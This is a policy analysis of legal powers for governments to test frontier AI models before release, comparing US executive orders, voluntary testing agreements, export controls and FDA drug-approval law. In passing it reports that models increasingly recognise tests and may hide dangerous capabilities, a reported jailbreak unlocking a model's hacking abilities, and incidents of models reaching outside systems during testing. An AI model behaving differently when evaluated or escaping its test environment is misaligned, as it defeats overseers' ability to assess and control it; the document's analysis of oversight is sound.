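# Legal Powers to Test AI Models Before Release: Lessons from Drug Regulation and Protection from Political Reversal

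## What pre-release access is and why its legal basis matters

Pre-release access is the ability of a government, or a tester it appoints, to examine an artificial intelligence model and its records before the developer lets outsiders use the model. Public bodies in Britain and the United States do this kind of testing, and have done so largely with the companies' consent. People disagree, most sharply in the United States, about whether officials should be able to demand access and to stop a release because of what they find.

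The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that such models are usually expensive to develop, have both harmful and useful applications, and pose risks to whole systems as well as to individual users. These traits don't provide a clear legal threshold, so laws usually define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. That proxy is becoming less reliable because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

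Deployment, or release, means making a model available to people outside the company, to varying degrees. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests or retrain it for their own purposes (fine-tuning). It can also let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A company can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A law that applies only to release does not cover this internal deployment.

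### What testers look for, and why the timing matters

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has several priorities. One is misuse, including how much practical help a model gives someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems. Another is the direct effect on people and society, including how far a model can manipulate its users' beliefs. Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to get the model to do what it should refuse. They may also want a version with its safeguards switched off, to see what the model can do without them. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, has agreements under which developers may supply such versions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI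 Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

The British institute, which has roughly 100 employees, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

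A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability can stay hidden until after release. Carpenter and Ezell raise an older problem, which is that red-teamers look for the harms they have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a fall in house prices as severe as the one that occurred.

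There is a fairly decisive reason to test open-weight models, those whose weights the developer publishes, before release rather than wait to observe real use. Once people have downloaded the weights, no one can recall them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this stops many casual users, but a determined user can keep a copy or find one elsewhere. That user can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot force a repair onto copies it does not control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that developers test for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm.

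The case for pre-release access is weaker for a closed model, which stays on the company's servers, because the developer can fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. The remaining concerns are harm done before the developer acts, disruption to businesses that have built on the model, and theft of the weights, though no one had publicly documented such a theft as of December 2025. The best open-weight models also trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so a capability that first appears in a closed model may be free to download soon afterwards.

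### Notification, examination and approval

People who argue about "government testing" often run together three separate powers: to be notified, to examine, and to forbid.

Notification means that the developer must tell the government something, such as that it is training a large model, what its own tests showed, or that an accident has happened. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers to report certain test results but gave officials no say over release. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is similar. Developers design their own risk management, disclose the evidence behind it and report serious incidents. Public bodies get some means of verifying the developers' claims, but no state official has to approve a model.

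Examination gives officials or their appointed testers access to the model, and perhaps to the developer's records and staff. They can have this access without any power to make the developer act on what they find. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for what NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes as pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research. If CAISI's staff found something alarming, the agreements would let them do no more than try to persuade the developer to address it. Persuasion can achieve a good deal, but only if the developer is willing to listen. British testers pass their findings to developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

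A government can have the power to forbid a model without having either of the other two powers. A House bill of July 2026 would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An official with such a power could in principle act on a newspaper story or a tip, without having seen the model or any test of it. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 combined the powers differently. Carpenter and Ezell note that it let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove them, but manufacturers did not need permission to start selling.

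Approval combines the power to require testing with the power to block release. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the data to decide whether the company may proceed to the next step. An approval rule for AI would make it unlawful to release a model until the regulator approved it. On their account, the testing and the veto strengthen each other. The company tests more because the regulator sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself. The regulator can also dictate how the tests are run, because it can refuse to act on any others. And a company with another product in development has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Without the veto, the regulator would lose much of this leverage over the quality of testing, which is the best reason to doubt that examination alone will be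 enough.

A law could require approval at a stage other than release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval requirements for training, publishing weights and offering access through a company's servers. A legislature could also introduce its powers in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a sequence for large training runs in which companies first notify the government, later submit a risk assessment, and only "in time" might need permission. So a person can consistently favor compulsory testing and oppose licensing. Companies' willingness to let testers in when asked is also weak evidence of how they would respond if testers asked them to wait.

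### Where the drug comparison came from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the familiar example of approval regulation, and proposals for an "FDA for AI" go back to 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. The phrase reached a wide audience at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). They were "a safety review like we used with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", an agency to monitor models already in use with authority "to call things back", and funding for AI safety research. The slogan still in use covers only the review before release and omits the power to recall models afterward.

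The following year, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell of Harvard carefully defined the slogan. They were cautious about applying it, mainly because AI testing still lacks the well-defined risks and large samples that drug trials rely on.

The Trump administration took up the comparison with drug regulation in May 2026, amid alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and within about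 two weeks Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) reported that it had been dropped. The order President Trump signed on June 2 requests access from developers but does not require it.

The camps do not divide neatly into industry and its critics:

- Supporters of licensing, among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman at the 2023 hearing, want the most capable models to pass set tests before release, under an agency that can take the license away.
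- The AI Now Institute sees merit in making companies prove safety before release, but warns that certification can become a box-ticking exercise and that the industry may capture the agency.
- Opponents such as Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, hold that models are closer to speech than to drugs, that permission would bring delay and politics, and that Congress should fund CAISI's voluntary testing instead.
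- IBM's witness in 2023 thought a new agency unnecessary and wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, leaving the technology itself alone.
- A group between these, including Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, prefers compulsory disclosure with outside verification for now, on the ground that governments need better evidence before they fix stricter rules.

OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory national requirements that include evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

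### Four legal instruments

The same testers could run the same tests on the same model under any of four legal arrangements. The arrangements differ in what happens if a company refuses to have its model tested or the government loses interest in testing.

A voluntary agreement between an agency and a company binds only those who sign it, and a company that declines to sign breaks no law. CAISI's arrangements are voluntary. The earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

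An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to tell agencies to seek access, set up a testing program or write a standard, but it can place a duty on a private company only where a statute (or, rarely, the Constitution) already gives the president that power. The June 2026 order sets up a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service says the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the danger.

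An agency rule, or regulation, is binding law that an agency writes under power the legislature has given it. In the United States, the agency usually publishes a draft and takes comments first. A rule can fill in what a statute leaves open, such as which tests count or what a company must submit, but a court can strike it down if it goes beyond what the statute allows.

A statute is a law passed by the legislature. Only a statute can create a new offense, a new licensing power or a general right to enter a company's premises against its will, so drug regulation is based on one, and the FDA makes its rules under it. Statutes are slow to pass, and AI changes monthly, so a statute can be out of date by the time it passes. Statutes are also much harder to undo than executive orders. A president cancelled the 2023 order on the first day of a new term, whereas repealing a statute takes another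 act of Congress.

Castro observes that the major developers have generally not objected to government access and that most already take part in testing. This is a fair point about whether legal compulsion is needed now, but current cooperation is a weaker guide to what a company would do in the case that matters most, when a tester finds something serious in a model the company has spent heavily on and its rivals are about to release their own.

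### Two failures of discretion

A statute that creates a power may still leave officials free to decide whether, when and against whom to use it. This freedom, called administrative discretion, can go wrong in two ways.

A regulator may have the power to test models and not use it. It may lack staff, have grown close to the companies, or answer to a new administration with other priorities. Something similar has happened in drug regulation, where the FDA often approves a medicine on the understanding that the manufacturer will carry out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count showing that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 such commitments for drugs approved in 2008. The companies were responsible for those studies, but a commitment means little if no one enforces it. Inaction is also hard to notice, because the public seldom learns that a test did not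 take place, whereas a company will complain loudly if the government blocks its model.

A regulator could also use its power selectively or without giving reasons. It might delay one company's model while approving a rival's, or object to a model more because of a political quarrel than because of safety. Castro asks readers to imagine the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War if officials had been able to hold up all of the company's releases, and treats this as a reason not to create any approval power. But the danger exists even without an approval statute. In June 2026 the administration used export controls, a power written for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. A dedicated law could at least specify the grounds on which officials may block a model, how long they may block it, and who reviews the decision.

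Fixing one of the two failures can worsen the other. A legislature worried about inaction will be tempted to grant wide powers so that officials can never claim they lack authority, but wide powers are the easiest to use against a disfavored company. A duty to test every frontier model addresses both failures, because officials can't choose which models to test or decide to test none.

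## Access by agreement and executive order in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the federal government got access to frontier models through two executive orders and a series of voluntary agreements. Congress passed no statute requiring developers to submit models for testing. Testing mostly continued, but its legal basis kept changing. In June 2026, the administration showed that it could take a model off the market without a testing law.

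### The 2023 order and the first testing agreements

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. One provision, however, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report on their training, their protection of the model's weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies for that purpose.

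President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act but did not change the Act itself. Congress had never told the Commerce Department to collect these reports, so officials could stop collecting them without breaking any law. Basing an executive order on a statute therefore makes it little harder to reverse.

The testing agreements lasted longer than the executive order. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The new administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI in 2025, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It is a little surprising that the agreements lasted longer, since they are legally weaker than an order, but they probably did so because both sides wanted the testing. The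 companies got specialists in weapons and hacking to examine their models, and the government got an early look at upcoming models. The agreements had not yet been tested by a serious disagreement, and the first one came in June 2026.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that alarmed officials. President Trump responded on June 2 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build a system for examining frontier models before release.

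Section 3(a) sets out how officials decide which models the system covers. They must create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting others. The order uses no computing threshold. A model qualifies only through its ability to hack, so the order would not cover one that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know exactly what level of capability would bring its model under the order.

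Under section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. These partners are organizations that receive a model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. Under the order, the government helps choose the partners, which gives officials some influence over who gets a valuable product first.

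Section 3 does not specify what happens after the 30 days. It gives officials no grounds for objecting to a release and does not require them to share their results with the developer. It also does not require them to test anything. The order requires officials to design a framework, but agencies would not violate section 3 if a company submitted a model and they did not examine it for a month.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not forbid them to restrict a model under another law. Section 5(a) expressly preserves whatever authority agencies already have.

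Under section 5(c), a standard clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit or the promised confidentiality, and a member of the public could not use it to make the government run a test.

The order also transferred leadership of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. They consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, among others. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the required work or which of them would do the technical part. The Service also warned that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

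Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the president could not have made it mandatory by order, because licensing would have needed a new act of Congress or an existing statute, and the order invoked no statute. The analysis predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose permits without plausible statutory backing. That analysis was sound as a reading of the order, but the administration turned to a different law.

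### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fable was the version of Mythos open to the public (Brennan Center, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

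Anthropic and the government gave very different accounts of the danger. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the government's account, which was that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround in Fable that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model.

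These accounts can't both be right about how serious the flaw was, and the government published nothing that would let an outsider decide between them. If the second is correct, the government had strong reason to act at once. Anyone with access to Fable would have had a tool that the company thought too dangerous to release without restrictions, and a public explanation of the workaround would have taught people to use it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is otherwise harshly critical of the episode, but it concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

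Fable had also undergone the kind of testing that the voluntary system was meant to provide. In the weeks before launch, by Anthropic's account, the US government, the British institute and several private organizations took part in thousands of hours of attacks on its safeguards. No one found a universal method of defeating them. Anthropic warned at launch that someone probably would eventually, since no developer can yet make a model fully resistant. So pre-release access did not settle whether Fable was safe to sell, and no agreement specified what should happen when a new weakness turned up after launch.

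The government did not disclose the legal basis for the letter. The best public reconstruction, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. The department has fairly regularly used them to require American makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to get a license before supplying particular Chinese customers.

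A letter of this kind ordinarily concerns named buyers in a foreign country. This one covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States, and a product that no export control had covered before. The reported worry was about hacking, and it isn't obvious how that fits a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, cited research that raised significant doubts about whether export law was ever meant to cover AI models. It added that developers had not been planning for such a step and would now have to watch for other creative uses of old laws.

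Export law was also poorly suited to the stated purpose because it distinguishes between foreigners and Americans. A model that helps people break into computers is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. The letter led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not be sure of blocking foreigners while keeping the model available to everyone else.

The controls lasted eighteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and the company began restoring access on July 1. The government negotiated a safety improvement, as a regulator with a proper blocking power would try to do. But it published no standard that the new safeguards had to meet, so other developers could learn little from the outcome.

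The secrecy also allowed suspicion about the government's motive. In February the Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were continuing that dispute rather than acting out of real fear of the model. Just Security said only that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance. No one has shown that the motive was political, but the administration could not easily rule that out while the letter and the reasons for it remained unpublished.

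### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI announced that, at officials' request, its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Still, the company thought it was the best way to reach a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

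The delay lasted only twelve days, and nobody cited a law requiring OpenAI to accept it. The Center for American Progress is certain that the company had noted what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the two events were two weeks apart. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) went further on the day of the announcement and called the supposedly voluntary program a de facto and involuntary system of preapproval. OpenAI asked, waited and was told it could go ahead, as a license applicant would. A statutory license would also come with written criteria, a deadline and some way to appeal.

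The framework that the June order called for was meant to replace this improvisation. The White House has said that it finished the document on August 1. Three days later it presented the terms to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to them, and it decided not to publish. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people and press reports that Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pulled together for Fortune:

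- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Companies should submit a model when it is as close as possible to ready for launch, and not send early versions.
- Officials from several agencies run the review, with no single agency responsible.
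- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees may have only limited use of it.
- Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework.

If the fourth point is accurate, the framework is unusual in covering internal deployment as well as release. The last point, the exemption for open-weight models, is harder to defend because no one can recall these models once they are released. A voluntary American framework could do little about the Chinese developers who publish many of the best ones, but that does not explain exempting American developers who also publish open-weight models. Some of those American developers did not welcome the exemption because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

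There is a reasonable argument for keeping part of the system secret. Hostile governments could learn from a published test of hacking ability what American agencies worry about and what they can detect, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. An administration that wants quick access to each new model also has reason to avoid a long public rulemaking. These arguments support secrecy about the tests and the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons for concealing who makes the decision, how long it may take, which companies have joined or what law applies. A government could publish all of that without revealing any test questions.

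Several groups tried to get the framework released. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, sued four federal bodies on September 1 to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of its participants and the legal authority behind it. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The GPT-5.6 episode makes this plausible, but outsiders cannot know it while the text is secret. On September 9, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy nonprofit, praised the administration's efforts to make AI innovative and safe and asked the president to publish the framework.

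By mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Adam Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The last question matters directly for safety because Britain's testers depend on developers' willingness to give them access. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

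### The White House Accord and the FTC's subpoenas

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models had reached outside systems during testing. The administration's answer was another voluntary document. On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed that developers should have four layers of control, as set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

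1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

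The list is broader than the June order, which dealt only with hacking, and it applies during training as well as at release. But no layer gives the government any access. The outside auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the published commitments don't require anyone to send them to CAISI or the NSA. The president called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

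The administration later set deadlines. The six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would audit against. A company that misses either deadline would break its promise to the president but would not violate any law.

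Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, was using its statutory power to compel companies to produce documents and testimony. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

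Of everything the government tried in these years, FTC subpoenas come closest to a regulator's right to see a company's files. A company that ignores one can expect the agency to ask a court to enforce it. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer law and mostly investigates after something has gone wrong. It has no team of model testers and no power to delay a release while it reads the documents. It also chooses whom to investigate, so it may not subpoena the next developer.

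### What access without a testing statute amounts to

Critics on the left and right describe the events of 2026 in similar terms. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made company by company without clear rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research group, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden. The Center for American Progress, on the left, worried that an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It also worried that an administration could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but no public rule would prevent them.

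The two camps disagree about the remedy. The James Madison Institute, a conservative policy group in Florida, opposes vetting before release in principle. It argues that when a company needs the government's approval to earn revenue, officials can extract concessions that have little to do with safety, and it cites China's control over what chatbots may say as the example to avoid. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set out the process in law, including a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic took a similar position that summer, on the night it lost its models, repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

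The institute is right to worry about leverage, but the government had leverage even without a vetting statute. The June order explicitly disclaimed licensing, yet within a month one company had withdrawn two models and another was waiting for permission to launch. A testing statute might have limited the government's power, but OpenAI had no such limits to appeal to during those twelve days.

The best argument for the administration's approach is its speed. Officials reached a working arrangement with the main developers about four months after Mythos was announced, while Congress was still considering bills. They also obtained extra safeguards on Fable in less than three weeks. But these results depended on the goodwill of a few companies and the attention of a president who had cancelled the previous system in a day in January 2025. No one in government had a duty to keep testing. A later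 administration could let the framework lapse without announcing it, and the public, which has never seen the text, might not notice for some time.

The export controls very probably rested on a statute, the act of 2018, whose breadth let the Commerce Department act so suddenly and explain so little. The trouble therefore did not come simply from the lack of a statute. A new law on testing would not change this if it left the 2018 act as it is, because an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to an "is informed" letter. The Center for American Progress seems to have seen this problem, as it wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any attempt to restrict a model, whichever authority officials use.

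## The ban on selling unapproved drugs, and what happens when the regulator is silent

Since 1938, section 505 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies to apply to the federal government before selling a new drug in the United States. Under the 1938 version, a company could sell the drug if officials did nothing for 60 days, but since 1962 it has had to wait for their approval. An AI law would have to choose between these two rules, and the choice matters nearly as much as the power to test, because a regulator may be too short of staff, or too uninterested, to decide anything.

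### How section 505 works

Section 505, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, begins by banning anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. The statute gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to approve drugs, which the FDA exercises.

To get a drug approved, a company files an application with full reports of its studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness. It also lists the drug's ingredients, describes how and where it makes the drug, and supplies the proposed labeling and any samples the agency wants. The company can ask beforehand for a meeting to agree on the size and design of its main trials. Officials must put any agreement in writing. Once testing begins, they can change it only with the company's consent or because the head of the reviewing division has identified a substantial scientific issue. This protects companies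 from repeated demands for more tests.

The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, either to approve the drug or to offer the company a hearing. A company that wants the hearing must ask for it within 30 days. The hearing must start within another 90 days, and the agency must rule within 90 days of the date it sets for final briefs. After that process, the FDA must refuse the application if it finds any of the following:

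- The company did not adequately test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods.
- The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or fail to show that it is safe.
- The manufacturing methods and controls cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
- The agency has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe.
- There is no "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the company claims.
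- The application leaves out required patent information, or the labeling is false or misleading.

If none of these grounds applies, the FDA must approve the drug. An official therefore can't lawfully refuse it out of dislike for the company, although several of the grounds leave a lot of room for judgment.

Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies, including trials in people, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. One such trial can be enough if the FDA decides that the science and some confirmatory evidence support it. Testimonials from doctors do not count. The standard also limits the right to a hearing, because under the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, a company that contests a refusal over effectiveness must support its hearing request with adequate and well-controlled studies.

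A company can appeal a refusal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. The judges must accept the FDA's findings of fact if the record reasonably supports them, and the refusal stays in force during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise. But section 505 allows appeals only against orders, so if the FDA never issues one, the company would have to sue under general administrative law to force a decision.

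### Why companies hand over their data

The FTC had to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI to see their safety records. The FDA seldom needs to subpoena a drug company before approval, because missing information counts against the applicant. If a company leaves out an unfavorable study of liver damage, reviewers who notice the gap can refuse the drug for lack of information without proving that it would harm anyone, and the company earns nothing from it in the meantime. If they approve the drug and later discover that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, the law requires them to withdraw the approval. Under an ordinary disclosure law, officials would first have to suspect that the study existed, then ask for it, and perhaps go to court.

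A ban on sales gets data only from companies that want to sell. A drug is worth little to a company that can't sell it, but an AI developer can get months of work out of a model it uses only internally. A release ban copied from section 505 would bring in no data about that model.

Drug trials are also harder to hide than AI tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies register the drugs they are studying with the FDA, and that hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the trials. An AI developer can run a test on its own servers and tell no one if it dislikes the result. An application would therefore be weaker evidence in AI than it is in medicine. Even the FDA does not rely on applications alone, since it can also inspect factories and records.

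If an AI statute copied the drug law's grounds for refusal word for word, the regulator might have to refuse every frontier model, because one of those grounds is having too little information to show that the product is safe. The FDA considers whether a drug is safe for the uses on its proposed label, and it has decades of experience with the tests. A general-purpose model has no comparable label, and testers have no agreed way to show that one is safe. An AI statute would need a narrower question, such as whether the model gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

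### Sixty days of silence, and thalidomide

The U.S. Congress passed the 1938 act after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. The act banned the sale of a new drug unless an application was in effect, but an application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after the company filed it. Officials could postpone that date to as late as the 180th day by giving written notice. To block the drug, they had to give notice, offer a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect. The company had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked.

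In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was weak and told the company, before the 60 days ran out, that its application was incomplete. The company sent more data, which started a new 60-day period, and Kelsey found that inadequate too. This went on for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked thalidomide to nerve damage, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors connected it with severe limb defects in newborns. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide.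 Richardson-Merrell gave up its application in March 1962.

Keeping thalidomide off the market was a triumph of drug regulation, but it depended on a single reviewer repeatedly acting in time. If Kelsey had been ill or had too many other files, thalidomide could have become lawful to sell without anyone deciding that it should. Even the 180-day limit would not have given her enough time. She gained the extra year by treating the application as incomplete, which a less stubborn official might not have done.

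The ban also had a serious gap in its loose exemption for research. While Richardson-Merrell waited for approval, it used the exemption to supply thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, who gave it to thousands of patients. Some American children with limb defects had mothers who took the drug this way. An AI developer could similarly give a model to a long list of "trusted partners" before its official release. Executive Order 14409 deals with this sensibly, at least on paper, by placing the government's 30-day period before the partners get access.

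### Unlawful until approved

An FDA history attributes the *Drug Amendments of 1962* to the "worldwide drug disaster" of 1961, which involved thalidomide. The amendments required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. This was an odd response to thalidomide, which had failed on safety. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and the disaster gave his bill the votes it needed. The amendments also tightened the research exemption. The FDA could now demand reports of animal tests before a drug was given to patients, and researchers had to get the patients' consent, with some exceptions.

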